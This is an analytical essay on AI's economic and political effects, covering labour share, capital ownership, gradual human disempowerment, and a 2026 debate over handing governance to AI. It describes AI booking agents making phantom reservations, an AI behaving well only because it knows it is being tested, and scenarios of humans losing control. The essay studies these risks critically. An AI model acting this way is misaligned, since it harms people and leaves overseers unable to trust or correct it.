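The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966 and again in 1983. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though railways had replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph had replaced the Pony Express. By 1960 only three million were left. *You are not a horse*, by the economist Brian Albrecht (2026), gives a later and higher peak of 27.3 million in 1920. The fall was 86 or 89 per cent, depending on which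 peak is used. Horses were as strong as ever, but an extra horse was "not worth its feed and care" (World Economic Forum, 2015).

The numbers support one part of the analogy. Horse employment grew for sixty years alongside new machines, but that growth did not show what would happen once a machine could do the horse's whole job. Two centuries of rising human employment likewise cannot show that people would keep their jobs if AI could do everything. But Leontief's warning about workers has not come true so far. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, as his warning would suggest, but has generally been far lower since.

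Albrecht argues that the labour share would collapse completely only if no spending paid for human work at any stage of production, from the farm to the café. Suppose AI does all the work in 85 per cent of the economy, and the other 15 per cent of spending goes to things such as elder care and live performance, where at least 30 per cent of it pays for human labour. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. At 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to be 13 times as large to pay workers as much in total as it did when they received 58.4 per cent. Growing that much would take about 130 years at 2 per cent a year, or about 16 years at Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent.

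Much depends on whether that 15 per cent holds up. Albrecht points out that people have spent more on services as goods became cheaper, and that industries which buy a lot of software pay a larger share of their income to workers than those which buy little. This evidence comes from a time when machines could not provide most services. He also reports the economist Philip Trammell's counterargument that AI could keep inventing new things for people to buy instead of human services, even if people still liked those services. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink has gone from half of the American soda market to less than a fifth, mainly because there are so many alternatives.

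Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply to Leontief that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Their example is Alaska, where voters chose by two to one to set up a fund that invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend was $1,884 in 2014, or about five dollars a day, so Alaska shows that such a scheme is possible but not that one could replace wages. The reply also does not refute Leontief's point about labour, because people could become as unnecessary to production as horses and still live well if they owned enough of what replaced them.

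### Living on what machines earn

Robin Hanson expected people to become rich capitalists, and owning even a small share of the compute can bring a very large income. In the last row of the earlier table, if each of the 100 workers also owned one per cent of the compute, each would receive nearly $50 million a year on top of a $50,000 wage. Those who owned none would have only the wage. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but living standards to rise sharply, because people also have other sources of income. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, so they have an interest in this optimistic forecast.

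Trammell and Patel are more pessimistic about who would receive the money. At present, capital and labour depend on each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate more capital, each unit earns less and wages rise. This has limited how far accumulation alone can widen inequality. Once robots can use the tools, additional capital no longer requires additional workers, and the limit disappears.

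Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 per cent owned no shares. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

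People own different mixes of assets, however. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City does not help make robots, and Trammell and Patel doubt that future quadrillionaires will want one. Shares in companies are most likely to gain value, especially shares in young private companies, which small investors cannot buy. The proportion of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

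Small differences in returns then compound. If large investors earn 12 per cent a year and small ones earn 10, the ratio of their fortunes grows about two and a half times in 50 years, even if both reinvest everything. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment for workers who are not yet very productive. Hanson's answer offers almost nothing to someone with no savings in a country with little capital, unless others share with them.

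Trammell and Patel therefore propose a steeply progressive tax on capital. In one way, it would be easier to justify than taxes are now, because people would no longer need a reward for working hard. But investors can move capital to countries with lower taxes. If investments earned 100 per cent a year, an investor who sent all new money to such a country would have at least twice as much there as at home after one year. At 5 per cent, that would take about a decade. The tax would need international agreement, and any country that refused to join could attract so much capital that the others could not punish it.

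### Whether the owners would stay owners

All these calculations assume that people keep what they own. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that they will, even without theft. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they should have been well placed to own the factories too. Yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries. The new wealth came from new kinds of capital that were hard to value, and much of it went to people who started with little.

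Beren expects AI agents to play the part of the industrialists. If 1 per cent of new value goes to them in each round of investment, the original owners' share falls geometrically and halves after 69 rounds. At 10 per cent, it takes seven rounds. People might still live far better than today, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can be a rising income.

The aristocrats lost to other people, though. If the law does not let AI systems own anything, what today's owners lose goes to other humans, and humanity as a whole keeps its share. Beren proposes a similar remedy, which is to prevent AI populations that can replicate, trade and support themselves. But he also points out that shareholders rarely understand a company as well as its managers do, and would understand one run by AI even less. They could receive dividends for years without influencing anything, so they would have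 an income but not a decisive role.

Owners could also lose their property to whoever controls the machines. A commenter in *On owning galaxies* argues that the head of an AI company might prefer ruling to merely being rich, and would have to buy off far fewer people than there are property owners. The economic models can't rule this out because they assume that courts will keep protecting property. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* focuses less on poverty, which even a little charity from enormous fortunes could end, than on the danger that today's differences in power become permanent.

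If owners contribute nothing, they depend on others continuing to respect their claims. One reader who replied to Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* could think of hardly any group that lost all its economic power and kept its political power. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of making people's income more secure. With a basic income, citizens receive money but control capital only through the politicians they elect. With a public investment fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. If citizens own shares themselves, they can vote those shares and collect dividends wherever the company moves. In the most extreme option, each citizen could have a switch that shuts down particular machinery, which would replace the power workers now have when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the switches sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous.

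They also think the pessimists may be too fatalistic, because almost every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour employers value little, above all the elderly. That is good evidence that people can stop producing without losing their income. But the workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Robot owners would have no comparable reason to expect that they will one day need the payments they make to everyone else.

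## Political theory: how people could lose influence without a takeover

Anyone who lives on a pension, a dividend or a public payment depends on the state to honour the claim. States have had practical reasons to look after their people because they need them to pay taxes, staff government offices and fight wars. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI generated the revenue and replaced the officials and soldiers.

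Under the gradual disempowerment argument, people would slowly lose influence as institutions stopped depending on them, without a sudden takeover. The argument doesn't assume that any machine wants control, which was the premise the comparison with gorillas depended on most. It also doesn't require superintelligence, only AI that can replace people in most of their work.

### Why institutions serve people at all

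The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
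4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will produce those results more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one drifts away from human interests, it pushes the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Much of the argument's force comes from the unintended influence in the second step. A government that orders its army to fire on a crowd risks the soldiers refusing. Their ability to refuse has protected many crowds, though no constitution grants it. A government with armed drones would not face the same risk. Clerks who leak documents and workers who strike can constrain their employers in a similar way. People rarely think of this as a safeguard, because no state has ever operated without human staff.

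Culture has also depended on people, since a song or a belief could spread only if somebody paid attention to it and passed it on. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, warned in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that culture could start to spread from machine to machine and drift in directions that harm people.

### One state, followed through

A hypothetical rich democracy taxes all income at 30 per cent and gets most of its revenue from wages. It spends $10,000 on training a nurse, which raises the nurse's career earnings by $50,000. The treasury gets $15,000 back in tax, so the training pays for itself even if no minister cares about nurses. Then AI and robots become able to do nursing more cheaply, and the training no longer raises anyone's pay. If the government instead spends the $10,000 on a power line to a data centre, and the owner's profits rise by $50,000, the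 treasury still gets $15,000.

Suppose a government keeps a nursing school open for another year because nurses and their families vote. By then, AI companies supply most of the government's revenue, so ministers also listen when the companies threaten to move abroad. Ministries replace retiring officials with AI, and eventually few people are left who could check a forecast or run a department without it.

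Some years later, parliament debates a higher tax on AI companies to pay for a basic income. Systems supplied by those companies forecast that revenue will fall, and AI writes most of what voters read about the proposal. Parliament votes it down. Nobody has rigged the vote or broken a law. The forecasts may even be right, but no one outside the companies can tell.

A basic income would replace lost wages but not lost influence. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People would then rely for everything on a government that no longer needed them.

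Parliament could reverse any one of these changes fairly easily at first. Reversing them becomes harder as they accumulate, because Parliament needs officials who understand the companies in order to tax them, and the money to hire those officials now comes from the companies.

### When a loss of influence becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often lump together. Extinction means that no human is alive. Irreversible collapse means that survivors can never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if billions of people were healthy and rich.

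Handing decisions to machines is not enough to meet this definition of disempowerment. A city might let AI control its traffic lights for fifty years without disempowering anyone, provided the council could still change the system's aims or replace it. To keep their influence, people need a practical ability to set important aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but they do not have to supervise every action or understand every component.

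It is hard to establish that a loss of influence would be permanent. People could have little influence now, or fail to recover it by a particular date, and still recover it later. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible because the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another's drift away from human influence. That is a good reason to expect recovery to be difficult, but people have regained power from entrenched rulers before. A stronger argument would have to explain why people had no remaining way to regain influence.

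### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their money from a resource, usually oil, rather than from their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Many such countries grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to cause a similar "intelligence curse", in which powerful organisations lose their incentive to invest in people once general AI does the work.

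*The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money.

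Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what rulers feared. Oil gives rulers little economic reason to provide welfare, but a credible threat of revolt can give them a political one. They find that such threats explain most of the Gulf monarchies' welfare states.

Norway gets about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, but almost three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. The share of revenue that comes from resources cannot by itself explain how well citizens fare. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. A study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

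A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. The objection is right about those two countries, but Masi and Ricciuti's finding covers more. If that finding holds for AI too, today's established democracies have a better chance than the phrase "resource curse" suggests.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be harder to withstand than oil. Oil runs out, so sensible governments eventually try to build other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. More importantly, oil never replaced Norway's civil servants, police or army. Oil states are evidence of what can happen when a government no longer needs its people's taxes, but not of the harder case in which it no longer needs their labour or obedience either.

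The history of weapons gives a rough idea of how much that need may matter. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research on the shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and they held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men. After it came into use, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. An army of drones could reverse that change. Drago and Laine admit that laws and customs also shape what a society does, but they think these incentives prevail in the long run, which in this example took centuries.

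The comparison with oil also assumes a fairly stable period in which AI can do every job but has not taken over. The same reader finds this implausible because AI would have to stop improving at the point where it could replace everyone but was still harmless. If Vinge was right about how fast events would move, there might be no time for a slow decline. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AI as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention. He thinks unprecedented freedom is also possible.

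### A proposed mechanism inside government

Kulveit and colleagues describe a general pressure on institutions. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests how it might work day to day. Policy myopia means dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower, larger dangers. Sahoo expects AI-run media to worsen it by promoting whatever holds attention. Governments would then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies. As they lost the people who could think ahead, they would delegate more to AI, which would keep applying the values its makers gave it even after the public's values had changed.

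In Sahoo's model, human capacity to challenge AI decisions changes each year according to

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δ*D* − α)

where *D* is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, δ is the yearly loss from delegating, and α is the loss from disuse, which applies only in years when people do not use their capacity. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year and halves in less than four years. In the simulations, it falls too low to recover after 15 to 20 years, or after anything from 8 to 50 years with other values.

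Sahoo takes comfort in the model reaching the same endpoint whichever values it uses, but this result follows from how Sahoo wrote the equation. The equation has no term for training new experts or rebuilding an office, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. Slower losses therefore delay the endpoint without changing it.

Sahoo also uses the American federal budget as a case study, reporting that spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. AI did not allocate that money, so the case cannot test the mechanism. The figures also need checking, because Sahoo puts prevention at about 86 per cent of all federal spending in 2007, but the government spent trillions that year, and $150 billion would be a much smaller share. Policy myopia is a plausible idea about how governments might decline, but it is still only conceptual, and nobody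 has tested it on a government that uses AI.

### What could stop the drift

Voters and owners can act while they still have leverage. Shareholders do not want to lose control of their companies, and presidents do not want to become figureheads. On this view, each powerful person has a selfish reason to refuse any arrangement that would take away their power, so people do not need to cooperate to prevent disempowerment.

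People who refuse to hand decisions to AI may lose to competitors who do. Suppose two rival firms use equally good AI. One tells it to make the firm as strong as possible, and the other adds that directors must approve every major decision. If approval takes a week and the first firm acts within minutes, the second may go bankrupt even though its directors keep control. A law could impose the same delay on both firms, but rival countries have no common legislature. Even if powerful people manage to protect their own influence, everyone else would remain unprotected.

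In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these scenarios portray the public as far too passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but hardly any that slows it, although disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict to begin before the most capable AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's social protections perhaps absorbing some of the shock.

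Jedlička gives good reasons to think that people will start resisting early, which is a serious problem for any forecast that human influence will decline smoothly everywhere. Early resistance is also the most likely to work. Striking screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, but employers would lose nothing if workers they didn't need went on strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt.

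**AI representatives** might defend people who lack the time or skill to defend themselves, by giving each citizen a loyal AI that reads legislation, spots threats and negotiates. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, but *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) explains why they would not be enough. Governments and companies would also have AI, and could afford much more of it. Someone who sues a large company today faces human lawyers, whom a clever person can sometimes outwit, but a cheap personal AI is unlikely to outwit the best system a company can buy. A company's AIs could also share information and act together more easily than millions of AIs with different clients.

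Representatives also need something to bargain with. They could help a great deal while their clients still had votes, savings and jobs, but even a brilliant representative could do little for clients with no rights and nothing to offer. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

Loyal AIs could even make things worse by each doing its job well. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three AI booking services in San Francisco. Each makes phantom reservations to secure tables for its own users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stand empty. Restaurants could probably fix this by charging deposits. A similar contest between governments or armies would be harder to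 fix, because no one could impose the equivalent of a deposit.

**Warnings from aligned systems** are another possible safeguard. If AI is honest and wise, people can ask it which arrangements would leave them powerless, and avoid those. This would remove one danger in the story of the parliament, where nobody could tell whether the forecasts were sound. But the pressure to go ahead anyway would remain, and good advice helps most when the person who receives it can act on it alone. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades, and their joint response still falls well short of the problem. Similarly, a company whose AI warns that the whole industry is heading for trouble may still lose money by being the first to stop.

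Welfare might outlast the need for people's work, as pensions do. But pensioners have votes and working relatives. Oman's rulers made concessions because they feared revolt, and Drago and Laine add that such a regime can withdraw its concessions when the fear passes. Norway is a better precedent, because its citizens controlled the state before the oil money arrived and still do.

Even if welfare payments lasted, people could live comfortably and still be disempowered. Their influence would depend on whether they could still change the terms of the payments.

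### Signs that the process had begun

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in Norway or Saudi Arabia, where it is about 75 per cent, the government would have less financial reason to invest in its citizens. This would be a warning rather than proof of harm, since Norway still invests in its citizens despite its oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and other capital.

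Sahoo proposes signs that people are losing influence inside government. Officials might challenge AI recommendations less often, experts in long-term planning might leave their posts sooner, or the gap between how long AI takes to recommend something and how long people take to decide might widen. Each of these could have a harmless cause. Officials should challenge AI less often if it makes fewer mistakes, and a faster computer widens the gap without changing who decides.

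Attempts to take back what people have delegated to AI would be more revealing, because permanent disempowerment means losing the ability to take it back. An agency could suspend an AI contract for a month and see whether its staff could still do the work. A legislature could raise a tax that AI companies oppose and see whether the government could collect it. One failure might be due to bad luck or bad management. But repeated failures in many countries, even where voters clearly wanted the attempts to succeed, would be hard to explain without a real loss of human influence.

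## Proposals: whether to hand decisions to AI or keep them

In autumn 2026, a public argument broke out over whether people should deliberately transfer authority over society's direction to AI systems. Such a transfer is called a handover, and it differs from the gradual loss of influence that could happen without anyone proposing it. "Handoverism" is the view that humanity should make a handover, or will have no choice. The term came from AI safety circles and reached a wider audience on 16 November, when the venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote that everyone thinking about AI should know it.

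### Five ways to let AI govern

Scott Alexander defended handing decisions to AI in an October essay, *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that AI could in principle take over like any other. As Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handoverism from wanting AI to replace humans as rulers of Earth at humans' expense, which almost everyone in AI safety opposes. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AI in positions of control might serve them best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

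Many democracies already do something similar with interest rates. Politicians were tempted to cut rates before elections, so parliaments gave the decision to unelected officials at central banks. Most voters do not feel this has ended self-government, partly because a parliament can take the power back by passing a law.

Alexander describes five versions of a handover, from limited oversight to full rule, and their names suggest what each would leave to people. "Kemalist AI" refers to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic and forced out four elected governments between 1960 and 1997. A Kemalist AI would leave elections, taxes and town bridges to people, and step in only if they broke the ground rules. "President Claude", named after Anthropic's model, would put an AI at the head of the government, and people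 would presumably keep a legislature and the right to choose someone else. In a "Parliament of Angels", benevolent AIs would make the laws, and people would depend on how well those AIs represented them. "Night Watchman" is an old name for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. People would run everything else but would not control the use of force.

The last version is "God". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes Alexander's suggestion that people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and tell it "please arrange the world as you see fit". People would then keep whatever the AI thought they should have, which might be a lot. An AI that cared about people might well let a town council decide about its own bridge, but the council would be deciding with the AI's permission. Teslo understands "God" to be the version Alexander prefers.

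The list is ordered by how much the AI would decide, not by how easily people could remove it. Voters can dismiss a president at the next election, but they could remove a guardian strong enough to overrule any government they elect only if the guardian agreed. The mildest version, which leaves people nearly all the daily work of governing, could therefore be harder to undo than making an AI president.

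### Waiting until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan that would postpone any handover (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, so that governments can see what is going on and enforce the rules, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

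The plan is meant to prevent two disasters. In the first, people lose control of their machines in a race. In the second, the machines obey perfectly, but a few people, or even one person, command the world's only superintelligences for some months. The group behind the plan expects that some of the options those machines would give their owners would amount to taking over the world, so keeping humans in control is not much comfort if only a few people have that control.

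*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the years of delay would go into solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. Even under this plan, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and people eventually hand over most decisions. In a comment on *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that by the epilogue, "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The author admits that AIs may not be wise enough for this by default, that making them so could be very difficult, and that the group should have thought about it more carefully.

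Ten extra years would give people time to find out which AIs deserve trust. But by 2040 nearly everyone would have been out of work for years, so they could no longer strike or withhold taxes on wages. To refuse the handover then, they would have to rely on institutions set up while governments still needed their work and taxes. The plan's promise to spread power therefore matters more than its date.

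### The case for keeping control

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, opens her 11 November essay with a conversation she had with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome to rule by a benevolent AI, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was still better than everyone dying.

She objects that even if the handover went well, people would be the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. She also doubts that AI developers are especially good at predicting AI's effects on society, though she thinks they sincerely believe in a handover and that outsiders have been too quick to dismiss the idea as marketing.

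Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, rejects what he calls the "silent consensus" of the AI industry, the belief that humans will eventually hand decisions over to AI. He first made the argument in a lecture at Harvard in October and published it the next month in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his own view and not the company's. He says people share the belief because they find a handover inevitable, not because they think it is good (quoted in The Harvard Crimson: *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

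Ball's evidence against inevitability is that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers expected. He thinks that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He is probably right, and this is a good reason to distrust their timing. But it is weak evidence about where the process ends, since horses and human chess partners also stayed useful alongside machines for decades.

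Ball does not think that elections alone will keep people in charge. In an earlier essay, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he made much the same argument as Kulveit and colleagues about rulers who no longer need people's cooperation, and added that people could be losing power while still voting on schedule. He wants a balance in which no company or small group can dominate the rest, as the American founders set rival ambitions against each other. He does not want to spread power as widely as possible, because then any malicious person could do enormous harm.

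Two of his principles concern handing decisions to AI. The first is that human institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs", even if they change into forms that would look strange today. The second is that when an AI does something that affects bystanders' safety or property, people should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. This would help a court decide who pays for the damage, but it would not guarantee that a person had made the decision. A director can be legally responsible for a choice that an AI made and nobody on the board understood.

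### OpenAI's two limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed keeping humans in control in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They believe AI should "maximize human empowerment", and give this as the reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports a stronger commitment, that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it and give up humanity's control over its future.

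One proposal is for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The same proposal would require a company to show that it has sufficient safeguards before its models pass each new capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

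The post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen to those that did not. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the whole post as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

A limit can move and still bind if someone enforces it. Cities allow taller buildings as engineering improves, but developers still can't build higher than the code permits, because the city writes the code and sends inspectors. OpenAI's proposal gives nobody the job of setting and enforcing the limit. An earlier OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence*, called for people around the world to decide AI's bounds democratically, but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design a process for this. Altman and Brockman now leave it to "society" to decide how far superintelligence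 should exceed human intelligence, again without specifying a mechanism.

The suggested measure of progress, perplexity, is also a problem, because a limit on it would have allowed most of the progress that models made between 2023 and late 2025.

OpenAI's commitment to human empowerment also has an exception. In *Our principles*, the company says it can imagine periods when it would have to "trade off some" of that empowerment. Any government would want a similar exception for emergencies, but someone outside the company would need to judge whether there was an emergency.

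### The quarrel over Anthropic

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said some employees agreed that people will, and in many cases should, transfer authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

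Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

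Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software. He would accept limits on how autonomously AI builds the next AI, and would slow or stop some uses to give people time to adjust to losing jobs. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if one central ruler decided faster, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

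He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Suleyman has promised a "humanist superintelligence" that works for people (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*).

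Axios stood by its report, and not everyone believed the denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. One of them may be the cofounder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that Parekh mentions that he expected a "handoff", though this doesn't show that he wanted one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements.

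The remarks Mills quotes show that Amodei favours letting AI decide in some fields, which he does not deny, but they don't show that he wants AI to govern. The evidence about what his employees want comes from anonymous sources. Everyone involved also had a commercial interest. Anthropic's shares had started trading the week before, and the executives objecting to its supposed philosophy ran its competitors.

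The companies agree that people should not hand control to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had warned against a "handover" of society. A week earlier, Altman had called giving AI control a "terrible idea", the same phrase Amodei used. Altman and Brockman differ about the risks and safeguards, however (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026)).

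Amodei's distinction is sound for single cases. Engineers can design a town's bridge without governing the town, and so could an AI. The distinction is harder to apply when the tasks add up. Suppose a welfare ministry lets AI check claims, then estimate each family's needs, then draft the payment rules, and then predict how parliament will receive them. Somebody can state each task, and an AI can complete it. After the fourth, the minister still signs the budget, but it would be odd to say the minister decides who gets what. Distributing resources, the example from Amodei's 2024 essay, is a large part of what governments do.

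### How many people want a handover

The most widely repeated number in this dispute comes from Teslo's essay. She estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She based this on conversations, not a survey, and had just arrived in the city. Her estimate seems to include both people who welcome a handover and people who are only resigned to one, such as the builder in her opening paragraph, but Williams repeats it as the share who "support" handover.

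Williams also calls a handover "extremely unpopular" with the general public. This is plausible, but the polls cited in coverage of the dispute measured other things. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and a November USC Annenberg survey that found broad support for more oversight. People can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, which worried 77 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents, without having an opinion about who should govern in 2040.

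The experiments on robot judges are more relevant, and in them the preference for a human had more to do with accuracy than with dignity. If opinion about government works the same way, opposition to a handover could be overwhelming now but fade once AI had run a few agencies well. A useful poll would ask people whether they would give AI a specific power, such as setting taxes, and then whether they would still do so if they could never take it back.

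### Whether AI would govern better

The argument from competence usually starts with cars. Its supporters say it makes sense for humans to drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars kill fewer people. They also argue that when AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational, and perhaps wrong. The experiments on supervision partly support this argument, and some hospital patients would die if humans kept control on principle.

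But driving has an agreed measure of success and millions of comparable journeys. Some government work is similar. An office can count how often it pays the wrong pension, and a flood service can count its false alarms, so people could test an AI on such work and let it take over where it did better. Deciding how much to spend on pensions and how much on flood defences is different, because pensioners and people who live by the river disagree about what counts as success. Even if an AI could predict the effects of every option, its predictions would not settle whose loss matters more.

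The most ambitious version of Alexander's proposal also can't be tried out first, because there is only one world to hand over. People could test an AI on ten thousand simulated crises, but an AI that knew it was being tested would have every reason to behave well, so the results might not show how it would act once in control.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that even general AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They regard the singularity as a leftover 1990s science fiction dream. Recent progress makes the technology harder to dismiss, but their doubt about bureaucracy does not depend on AI's limitations, because an office that serves people has to find out what they want, and people often don't know until somebody makes them choose.

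### Who would have to agree

For the "God" version, Alexander requires that people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned. It matters who "our" includes. If the staff of one company ran the tests and then typed the instruction, a few thousand people would have changed the government of eight billion. Even if the AI were perfectly benevolent, most of humanity would have had no part in choosing it.

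A worldwide referendum would answer some of the objections to handing power to AI, but it would still bind people who voted no and everyone not yet born. Ordinary constitutions do this too, but later generations can amend them. If people voted to hand over power permanently, no later vote would have any effect.

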